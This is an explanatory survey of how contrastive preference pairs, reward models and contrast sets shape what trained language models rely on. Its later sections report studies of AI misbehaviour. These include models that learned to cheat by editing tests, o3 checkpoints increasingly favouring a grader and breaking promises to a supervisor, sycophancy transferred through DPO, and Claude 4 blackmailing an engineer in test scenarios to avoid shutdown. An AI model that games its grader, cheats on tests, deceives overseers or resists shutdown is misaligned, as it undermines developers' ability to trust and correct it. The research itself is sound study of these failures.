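If the model that writes the preferred answers uses bullet points in 70% of them, and the model that writes the rejected answers uses them in 40%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 65% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. A habit can also be more common in the preferred answers in maths and in the rejected answers in coding, so that it looks harmless across the whole dataset but still predicts the label within each subject.

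Curci and colleagues took a dataset built with many models and a judge, and regenerated its answers with fixed pairs of models and no judge. Training on the original data raised a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score by 4.8 points, while the fixed pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Using more models to write the answers, still without a judge, recovered some of the loss for most of the models they trained. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that fixed pairs matched the original data on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so how well the method works seems to depend on which models are involved.

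Huang and Goyal ran a cleaner test by keeping the answers the same and changing only the labels. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B answered the same prompts. When a reward model chose the better answer in each pair, about 70% of the preferred answers came from Gemma, and training raised a small Llama model's AlpacaEval win rate from 14.2% to 20.0%. When Gemma's answer always counted as better, the win rate fell to 10.3%. The trained model picked up Gemma's habits, such as using more emojis.

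A habit can pass to the trained model even if no answer in the data displays it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. For OLMo-3-7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. In about half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, and the 32B model gave in 22.5 times as often as the 0.6B model. Training on those pairs alone led to a rate of 35%, while swapping the preferred and rejected answers led to 0.6%.

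Yet only 4% of the full dataset consisted of conversations with more than one turn. The researchers found just 11 examples where a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect. When they trained 15 models on pairs of answers from different authors, the log ratio of the two authors' rates explained 76% of the variation in the results. Imitating only the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, so most of the effect came from the contrast between better and worse answers.

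These results complicate the advice to make the two answers similar. The pairs in this study looked neutral to a reader, and the relevant difference was slight in each pair but present across many. In CLAIR, a stronger model revises the original answer, so the two answers also have different authors. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test whether the trained model picked up the reviser's unrelated habits.

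### Irrelevant patterns planted in the preferred answers

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious features in training data. In one dataset, the preferred answers contained a date and the rejected ones didn't, whether or not the question called for one. Other datasets restricted the preferred answers to a narrow range. The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training pairs. The researchers trained Llama models of three sizes with DPO, KTO (which learns from answers marked good or bad) and supervised fine-tuning (which only imitates the preferred answers). Each table cell shows average accuracy in per cent, first with 10% of pairs affected and then with 90%.

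| Task and planted pattern | Fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, solutions contain certain common words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, results lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a document, answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Questions on a document, answers come from late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
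| Questions on a document, preferred reply is "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

On questions about documents, DPO and KTO usually scored lower than fine-tuning, but they lost less accuracy as the planted pattern became more common. DPO's accuracy never moved by more than three points in these tests. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods are more robust in maths and more vulnerable on document questions, but the second claim mistakes lower accuracy for greater sensitivity to the pattern.

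That stability may partly reflect gentler training, since the preference methods made one pass over the data while fine-tuning made three, and their learning rates were four to seven times lower. A model could also add a pointless date to every answer without losing accuracy.

### Editing one quality at a time

The linear scorer suggests two remedies for a reward model. One is to make pairs that differ only in a quality that matters. The other is to add pairs that differ in everything else and mark them as ties. Crome, the method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses both:

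1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its two answers and names the qualities that should count, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to change one of those qualities. A weak answer gets an upgraded version, which counts as better than the original, and a strong answer gets a degraded version, which counts as worse.
3. The researchers attach both the new pairs and the original pairs to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now any use, so they label the pair a tie.
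4. They keep the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and train on these together with the original data.

For a tie between answers A and B, the loss is −½[log σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)) + log σ(*s*(B) − *s*(A))], which is smallest when the two scores are equal. Suppose an upgraded answer is both more accurate and longer than the original, and training on this pair has given accuracy and length a weight of 0.5 each. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question and labeled a tie, their difference in accuracy no longer counts, but one is still longer. One training step on this tie lowers the weight on length from 0.5 to about 0.38 and doesn't change the weight on accuracy.

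This is why Crome needs no list of spurious features. Step 2 gives no weight to features the edit leaves unchanged, and step 3 works against features that change along with the edit, even ones nobody has thought of. But the language model has to identify the right qualities, change only the one it was asked to change, and change it in the right direction. No edit teaches an important quality that the language model fails to identify. The ties may also penalise qualities that are good whatever the question, such as courtesy.

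The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The "pairwise" models take both answers as input together, while the "separate" ones score each answer alone, as in the formula at the start of this section.

| Training | Pairwise, all | Pairwise, safety | Pairwise, reasoning | Separate, all |
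|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 81.2 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 79.1 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 74.7 | 87.3 | 83.5 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 87.1 | 94.4 | 85.5 |

The gains were largest on safety and reasoning. On the harder chat questions, the Crome model that scores answers separately was three points behind RRM. The researchers also used reWordBench, which alters RewardBench's texts without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% from RewardBench to reWordBench, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead on reWordBench comes from its higher accuracy on RewardBench.

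In a best-of-*N* test, a model writes *N* answers and the reward model picks one. A larger *N* makes it more likely that some answer earns a high score through a flaw in the reward model. With 4 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's choice in 14%. With 32, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome less often chose answers that complied with harmful prompts, and it chose refusals to harmless prompts about as often as the ordinary reward model did.

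Removing the ties made Crome less accurate on both benchmarks. Ties under an unrelated question worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties were those in which the language model rewrote the worse answer to match the content of the better one but kept the worse answer's style. With a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench, still ahead of RRM's 82.5%. The method therefore doesn't depend on Gemini, though a better editor seems to help.

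### Separating the features inside the reward model

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that uses no edited answers. It splits the reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from the first part alone. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold. A second scorer predicts the preference from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those predictions fail. The model must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together.

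To test CausalRM, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. On test pairs where the phrase appeared equally often on both sides, an ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after clean training, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits information but doesn't split the representation, lost 4.0 points.

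It isn't obvious why the split should help. The phrase predicts the preference in this data, so the training objective doesn't directly favour treating it as irrelevant. The second scorer even pushes predictive information out of the part meant for irrelevant features. InfoRM's result suggests that most of the protection comes from limiting information. That limit favours simple predictors, and a spurious feature can be simpler than quality. Crome, by contrast, uses a language model's judgement to add new information about what should count.

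### Does a better reward model train a better model?

A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is a poor guide to how well it trains another model. On unfamiliar maths problems, InfoRM was nearly as accurate as the ordinary reward model (82.5% against 83.0%). But a model that solved 80.0% of such problems before training solved 83.1% after training with the ordinary reward model, 89.6% with CausalRM, and only 49.9% with InfoRM. InfoRM's scores kept rising during training while the model's answers got worse.

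*RewardBench 2* (2025) has a similar result without such a collapse. In one group of eight reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The highest-scoring trained model came from the reward model with the lowest benchmark score.

One reason is that accuracy measures only which answer the reward model scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.501 and a bad one 0.500 ranks them correctly but provides almost no training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores varied little trained a language model less well than some less accurate reward models did.

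Another reason is that training searches for answers that score highly, including kinds that the benchmark doesn't contain. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make the trained model's answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length much steadier and gave better results on a chat benchmark that corrects for style. Crome's researchers tested Crome by having it select among finished answers, which puts less pressure on a reward model than training against its scores.

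## How can one test what a trained model depends on?

A test set usually comes from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works on one also works on the other. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) give an example from the inference dataset SNLI in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In both the training and test items, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the second sentence follows from the first. A classifier that takes "cat" as a sign of contradiction therefore gains accuracy on both.

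In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and found that accuracy on ordinary MNLI items did not show which models relied on word overlap. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on those items. On items that swap subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A model that relies on word overlap gets the swapped items wrong because both sentences contain the same words.

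### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues recommend that dataset creators also write *contrast sets*. The creators first list the abilities that the dataset should test. They then change test items in small ways that call on those abilities and usually change the correct answer. In one task, a model receives two photographs and a sentence about them, and classifies the sentence as true or false. If the sentence describes two dogs of similar colour, the writer can change "two" to "three" or "dogs" to "cats", or replace a photograph.

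The writers don't look at a model's answers while they edit, because doing so would make the set target that model's weaknesses. The researchers also kept contrast sets out of the training data so that a model couldn't learn the writers' habits from them.

A model's *consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every item right, including the original. Suppose a classifier labels 100 film reviews. It relies on the reviewer's opinion in 30 and on genre in the other 70, where genre happens to suggest the right label 60 times. An editor then reverses the opinion in every review without changing the genre.

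| Classifier goes by | Reviews | Original right | Edited copy right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Genre | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 40 | 30 |

The classifier is 90% accurate on the original reviews, but its consistency is only 30%, which is the share of reviews where it uses the opinion.

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a model that was strong at the time on each. The table shows six of the results as percentages.

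| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Sentences about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Each review has one edited copy with the opposite label, so a classifier that gives both versions the same answer gets exactly one right. BERT's consistency of 77.8% on film reviews is about the lowest that its two accuracies allow, so it almost never got both versions wrong. For almost all of the remaining 22% or so of reviews, its answer didn't change when the opinion did.

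The last row comes from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, yet it rarely got both versions of such a sentence right. It seems to have relied mostly on the words up to "with". An ordinary test set might never reveal this, because few sentences share the same three words, such as "demanded talks with".

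Consistency also depends on the size of the sets. A model that makes random errors on 10% of items gets every item right in 81% of sets of two, but in only 59% of sets of five. Comparing models on the same sets is therefore safer than comparing consistency scores across datasets.

The edited items could simply be harder, so the researchers tested people too. On film reviews, people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions. But on one reading task, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so difficulty may explain part of the model's drop.

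A model that fails a contrast set isn't using the intended feature properly, but a model can also pass without using it properly, because the writers can't try every edit. In most contrast-set pairs, the edit changes the correct answer. A tester therefore needs other tests too, such as the correct and relocated suggestions that showed the limits of consistency training.

### When minimal pairs mislead

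Even a failure can mislead if the pairs differ from the text the model handles in use. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, showed this with English–German translation models. They paired each English sentence with a correct German translation and a copy of that translation with a planted error, then checked which of the two the model gave the higher average log-probability per token, without having it translate anything.

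Translation models practically never make two of the planted errors: replacing a noun with "Ding" (thing) and using the genitive case after prepositions that need the dative. The other two, deleting the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause, are known faults of such models. The table shows the percentage of cases in which small models trained on a larger model's translations preferred the correct version.

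| Planted error | Human translations | Machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Genitive for dative | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| "un-" deleted | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Clause left out | 71.3 | 86.3 |

On pairs made from human translations, the models preferred the wrong case almost 9% of the time, although they hardly ever produce it. They had trained only on machine translations, so human ones were unfamiliar, and how a model ranks unfamiliar sentences is weak evidence of what it will write. Using pairs made from machine translations removed most of these false alarms.

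Some of the improvement may come from easier test pairs. Vamvas and Sennrich dropped machine translations that they couldn't check automatically, which cut the test for the wrong case from 3,404 pairs to 635 and probably removed some of the harder ones. They also note that human-written pairs remain useful for testing how a model handles unusual text.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

A contrast set covers only what its writers think of. UNMASK, the system by Ravuru and Srivastava that writes and checks invariance edits, starts by looking for suspects:

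1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system keeps patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It looks at items where a pattern is present but the correct label is a different one. If the classifier chooses the predicted label unusually often there, the pattern goes on to the last step.
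4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out, and the system confirms the shortcut if the classifier's probability for the predicted label falls by a clear margin on average.

On MNLI, the second step produced ten patterns, including several forms of word overlap and negation. The full test confirmed that BERT depended on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, even though both models had trained on the same data. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher in pairs with that pattern. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it.

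On two sets of film reviews, the system had enough examples to test 13 words or patterns that predicted sentiment, and it confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success, since the task is about words that express an opinion. But the edits had to preserve the opinion. Replacing "awful" with "dreadful" would leave a classifier's answer unchanged even if it relied heavily on negative words, so the result shows only that the classifier didn't depend on those particular patterns.

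In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An edit can still change other properties of the text, and when several patterns occur together, GPT-4o removes them all at once. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. The system can only find shortcuts that a line of code can express, which excludes shortcuts such as a topic or a writing style.

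### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

A language model may depend on something that isn't in its input, such as what it has learned about how graders score its answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developer's wishes, so neither ordinary tests nor further training on the grader's scores can distinguish them.

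A tester could state a grader's preference in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe it or may recognise the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore change the belief through training. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use *synthetic document fine-tuning*. This means training a model on invented articles, memos and papers that treat some claim as true, after which the model tends to answer and act as if it were. Their method, contrastive belief training, works as follows:

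1. The researchers choose a matter of coding style with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They train one copy of the model on about 9,200 documents. Half describe a grader that rewards double quotes, and half describe another authority that wants single quotes. This authority is either users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
3. They train a second copy on documents with both preferences reversed.
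4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses double quotes.

The documents describe only what the authorities want. If they also described AI models obeying the grader, a copy might just imitate those models.

Let *R* be the share of answers with feature *f* (here, double quotes), *G* the grader and *D* the other authority. The measure is

gap = *R*(*G* wants *f*, *D* wants not-*f*) − *R*(*G* wants not-*f*, *D* wants *f*).

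If the first copy uses double quotes in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

A rate *R* that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction, so the researchers mostly compare log-odds, log(*R*/(1 − *R*)), instead of raw rates. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4, and going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5.

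### Why one copy is not enough

A model that learns only that the grader rewards double quotes may start using them to please the grader, or because it has inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues call the second case *belief transfer*, and it spoiled their first experiments. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an EU law that required a certain way of building lists. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote its code that way. In these experiments, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. Giving two authorities conflicting preferences makes it much harder for the model to infer that one wants what the other wants.

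Results from a single copy with conflicting beliefs would still be hard to interpret. If the copy used double quotes 70% of the time, it might have done so before the training, or mentions of double quotes in the documents might have made it more likely to use them. Both copies started with the same habit and were trained on documents that mention both styles, so subtracting one copy's result from the other's should largely cancel these effects.

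### Checks on models with known dispositions

To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please one authority: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority the model had learned to please. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on the list-building feature.

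On the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader despite its training. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and the training moved it towards the user on all four sets. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the check is better support for comparing versions of a model than for interpreting a single gap on its own.

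A second check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding code that passed tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour on the list-building feature rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately judged that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

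This agreement is useful evidence because the documents never mentioned editing tests. In these two models, learning to cheat went with greater sensitivity to the grader's preferences in general. The two need not occur together, since a model can cheat out of narrow habit without regard for the grader, or seek reward without cheating.

### What happened as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering every pair of authorities, three style features and both directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

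On average, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of longer programming exercises. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and user probably shrank.

Better memory for the documents could produce a similar pattern. If the early checkpoint already slightly favored the grader, a later checkpoint that recalled the documents more often would show a larger gap. The flat gaps between the other authorities don't rule out this explanation, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would have a gap near zero however well it recalled the documents.

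Later checkpoints did mention the documents' claims more often in their reasoning. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. But on each of the ten task sets, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers qualified, and on several none did. The result is evidence against the memory explanation, but it rests on little data from the early checkpoint.

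The researchers also replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. In one test, the model needs a restricted editing tool to complete its work but can get access to it only by promising a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap in log-odds |
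|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The 9% rate is more informative because the model became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents also said that its developer's leadership preferred a finished task. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports, produced similar results.

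These honesty experiments compared only the grader with the leadership, so they can't show whether the gaps between other authorities would be flat here too. All the o3 results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and usually from a single trained copy per condition. When the researchers repeated one condition five times on a smaller model, the rates varied by only four to six points, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%.

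### How deep the new beliefs go

The method assumes that training on documents changes the intended belief and little else. Jose and Stastny (2026) give a reason for caution in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (earning reward through flaws in the scoring) as acceptable because it helps developers find those flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning.

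Next, they used reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, which taught the model to cheat. Learning to cheat this way can also make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, for example by blackmailing someone. A prompt during training that called the cheating acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour, so really believing that the cheating was acceptable should have prevented it too. But the models trained on documents misbehaved more than models that had seen neither the documents nor the prompt. They scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

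Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views did affect the model's later behaviour. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add new associations but do not easily override existing ones. An authority's taste in quotation marks is probably new to a model, whereas the claim that OpenAI's leadership prefers finished tasks to honesty probably conflicts with what it has already learned. The model may therefore hold the beliefs behind the honesty results less firmly than those behind the style results.

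If the model believed neither set of documents, the gap would shrink towards zero. A zero gap could therefore mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the training failed. It would be worse if the model believed the documents about the grader but doubted those about the leadership, because it could again infer that everyone shares the grader's taste, and show a gap without seeking reward. When Højmark and colleagues asked early and late checkpoints how realistic the documents seemed, the late checkpoints gave slightly lower ratings, by similar amounts for every authority, though the researchers regard this as weak evidence. They also expect that more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

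Even a reliable gap wouldn't show why a model follows the grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Under oversight, both kinds of model produce a gap because both adjust their behaviour to what they believe the grader rewards. A model that seeks approval only as a means would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it.

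## How far can pairs tell a model what its developer intends?

A contrastive pair gives the right output for two inputs, which shows whether one difference between them matters in that case. It doesn't explain why, or show how similar other inputs must be for the same verdict to hold. The developer usually has a more general rule in mind, which the model has to infer by itself from the examples.

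### Four requests about a laptop

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to decline requests because of their purpose and not their vocabulary. Four short prompts cross a harmful purpose with an alarming word:

| No. | Prompt | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I hack into my own laptop? | Help |
| 2 | How do I get into my own laptop? | Help |
| 3 | How do I hack into my ex's laptop? | Decline |
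| 4 | How do I get into my ex's laptop? | Decline |

Prompts 1 and 2 form an invariance pair, as do 3 and 4, because only the alarming word changes. Prompts 1 and 3 form a flipping pair, as do 2 and 4, because only the owner changes. Each pair excludes some mistaken rules and leaves others:

| Mistaken rule | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline if the prompt contains "hack" | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
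| Decline only if it contains both "hack" and "ex" | Fits | Excluded | Fits | Excluded |
| Decline if it contains either word | Excluded | Fits | Excluded | Fits |
| Never decline | Fits | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Always decline | Excluded | Fits | Excluded | Excluded |

If the alarming word and the owner were the only features, 16 rules would be possible. Any one pair is consistent with four of them, and the four prompts together are consistent with only one, which is to decline when the laptop is the ex's.

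The developer meant something else, though. Changing "my own" to "my ex's" changed the likely purpose of the request, but it also changed the owner and brought in an ex. At least three mistaken rules therefore fit all four prompts. New requests show where they go wrong:

| New request | Decline if "ex" appears | Decline if the device is someone else's | Decline unless "own" appears | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
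| My gran forgot her password and asked me to help. How do I get into her laptop? | Help | Decline | Decline | Help |
| How do I secretly read the messages on my boss's phone? | Help | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| How do I use my own laptop to empty a stranger's bank account? | Help | Help | Help | Decline |

Adding these requests to the training data with the right labels would exclude all three rules. But each request also adds new wording on which a model could base another mistaken rule. For example, a model could learn from the first request to help anyone who mentions permission, including a thief.

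Sometimes the text doesn't show the user's purpose. An owner and a thief can both type "How do I get into this laptop?", and no pair can separate two identical prompts. The developer has to pick one response for both people by weighing how much it would help owners against how much it would help thieves.

### What the pairs leave open

The developer had to think of alarming words before writing prompts that varied them. Not every feature has to be anticipated this way, since flipping pairs also work against unedited features that nobody had in mind, and automatic searches can suggest further contrasts. However, the developer can't delegate the judgement of which response is right for each new contrast.

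Any finite set of labels also leaves many ways to fill in the rest. With five yes-or-no features there are 32 possible inputs and 2³² possible rules, and four labelled prompts still leave 2²⁸ of them, about 268 million. Ordinary examples have the same problem, and written rules have gaps too. Most of those 268 million rules are arbitrary patchworks that a model is unlikely to learn. But the labels still determine only a small part of which rule the model learns, and the rest depends on its tendency to learn some kinds of rule rather than others. That tendency can lead to the wrong rule, as it did in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings, where "more headings are better" fitted every pair as well as "three headings are best".

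Trade-offs are harder to express, because a clean pair varies one thing at a time. Suppose a developer scores an answer as

*a* × helpfulness − *b* × risk.

A preference pair that differs only in helpfulness shows that *a*, the weight on helpfulness, is positive. One that differs only in risk shows that *b*, the penalty for risk, is positive. Both pairs are consistent with any positive ratio of *b* to *a*. To learn the ratio, the model needs pairs that differ in both helpfulness and risk. If the developer prefers an answer that is three units more helpful and one unit riskier, *b* is less than 3*a*. If the developer rejects an answer that is one unit more helpful and one unit riskier, *b* is greater than *a*. Together these pairs place *b* between *a* and 3*a*, and further pairs can narrow the range.

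So pairs can convey a trade-off, but only if the two examples differ in more than one feature, which makes the pair harder to interpret. Risk also has no standard units, and the right trade-off may differ between medical advice and cookery. Some preferences may not break down into features at all. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, mention a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate preferences about bounciness, colour or size.

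A developer also can't write a pair for a situation that nobody has foreseen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had this problem with Claude 4. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that the great majority of the model's safety training consisted of conversations without tools. That had been enough for a chatbot, but when the model worked as an agent in fictional test scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A developer can add the missing cases afterwards, as Anthropic did, but by then the model has already had to act without them.

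### When a grader supplies every label

The laptop example assumed that the labels were right. A developer with thousands of prompts usually leaves the labelling to a grader, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. Two policies then compete, doing what the developer intends and doing what the grader rewards. Which of them fits a pair depends on who labelled it:

| Source of the label | Grader and developer agree | Grader and developer disagree |
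|---|---|---|
| The grader | Both policies fit | Only doing what the grader rewards fits |
| A better source | Both policies fit | Only doing what the developer intends fits |

More pairs from the same grader therefore can't help, because they either leave the policies tied or favour the wrong one. For example, a coding assistant's grader might run 20 tests. One program solves the problem properly but fails a test because of a small slip. Another calculates nothing and returns the 20 answers needed to pass. The grader scores the second program higher, but an engineer who reads the code prefers the first. Only the engineer's label discourages the model from writing code just to pass the tests.

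Kutasov and colleagues came across a grader of this sort. They wanted to train Claude on transcripts in which it had behaved well in ethical dilemmas, and one method was to select transcripts using scores from the preference model in Anthropic's ordinary training. This worked worse than having a language model check that Claude had not taken the unethical option. They think the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in these dilemmas, much as Claude itself was.

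A better source of labels solves the problem only for the grader it replaces. The engineer is now a grader too, and the rule "write whatever will satisfy the person or program that checks this" fits the engineer's labels as well as it fits the test results. If the model can tell which programs the engineer will read, it can write honest code for those and cheat on the rest. Choosing the programs to read at random and in secret makes this harder.

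Even perfect labels wouldn't fully convey what a developer intends. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a reward-seeking model believes its grader rewards. This problem is inherent in training, because any label a developer trains on becomes part of what the model is rewarded for. Højmark and colleagues' method measures reward-seeking but doesn't teach the model what the developer intended.

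This ambiguity may matter less in practice. Varied pairs exclude many rules at once, and pretraining makes some of the remaining rules more likely than others. Pretraining data includes a lot of text about passwords and permission, so a model is more likely to learn to decline because "the user has no right to do this" than because "the prompt contains 'ex'".

When examples are ambiguous, a model's existing preferences can decide which feature it uses. Si and colleagues prompted models with examples whose labels fit both the logical relation between the sentences and the type of document, government report or fiction. The text-davinci-002 model usually went by the logical relation, but the original GPT-3 went by the document type on 87.9% of the test items where the two features implied different labels. The examples were equally ambiguous for both models, so the difference came from earlier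 training.

Preferences like these help when the developer's intention is a common one. They protect less against reward-seeking, because a capable model can probably represent "what the developer wants" and "what scores well" about equally easily. Further training can also push a model toward one or the other, as it did with the o3 checkpoints that increasingly favored the grader.

### Naming the feature in words

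A developer can name the feature that matters instead of leaving the model to work it out. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) do this with *focus instruction tuning* in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*. They fine-tune a model on prompts that specify which feature to use or ignore, and the right label depends on that instruction.

In one dataset, they had a language model work the word "Pineapple" or "Bayesian" into short film reviews, and tied "Pineapple" to the negative label. A favourable review that contains "Pineapple" should be labelled "positive" if the instruction is to go by sentiment or to ignore the keyword, and "negative" if the instruction is to go by the keyword. The two prompts amount to a flipping pair in which the instruction changes and the review stays the same. But training draws one instruction at a time and doesn't link the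 two versions.

Another dataset used natural language inference and tied each type of text to a label, such as travel writing to "the second sentence follows". The table compares focus instruction tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts and their true labels. Each figure is the percentage of answers that matched the instruction, averaged over four test sets.

| Model | Told to use meaning, ordinary | Told to use meaning, focus | Told to use text type, ordinary | Told to use text type, focus |
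|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 87.5 | 33.4 | 96.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 86.5 | 35.2 | 92.9 |
| Vicuna 13B | 89.0 | 80.7 | 33.7 | 89.4 |

A developer who only ever wants the true label gains nothing here from naming the feature, and with Vicuna loses eight points. But naming it lets the developer change the intended feature later by changing the instruction, without new training. This doesn't work after ordinary fine-tuning, because the model keeps giving the true label whatever the instruction.

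The experiment doesn't test whether naming a feature can overcome a shortcut in the training data. Lamb and colleagues balanced the inference data so that the type of text did not predict the true label, which left ordinary fine-tuning with no shortcut to learn.

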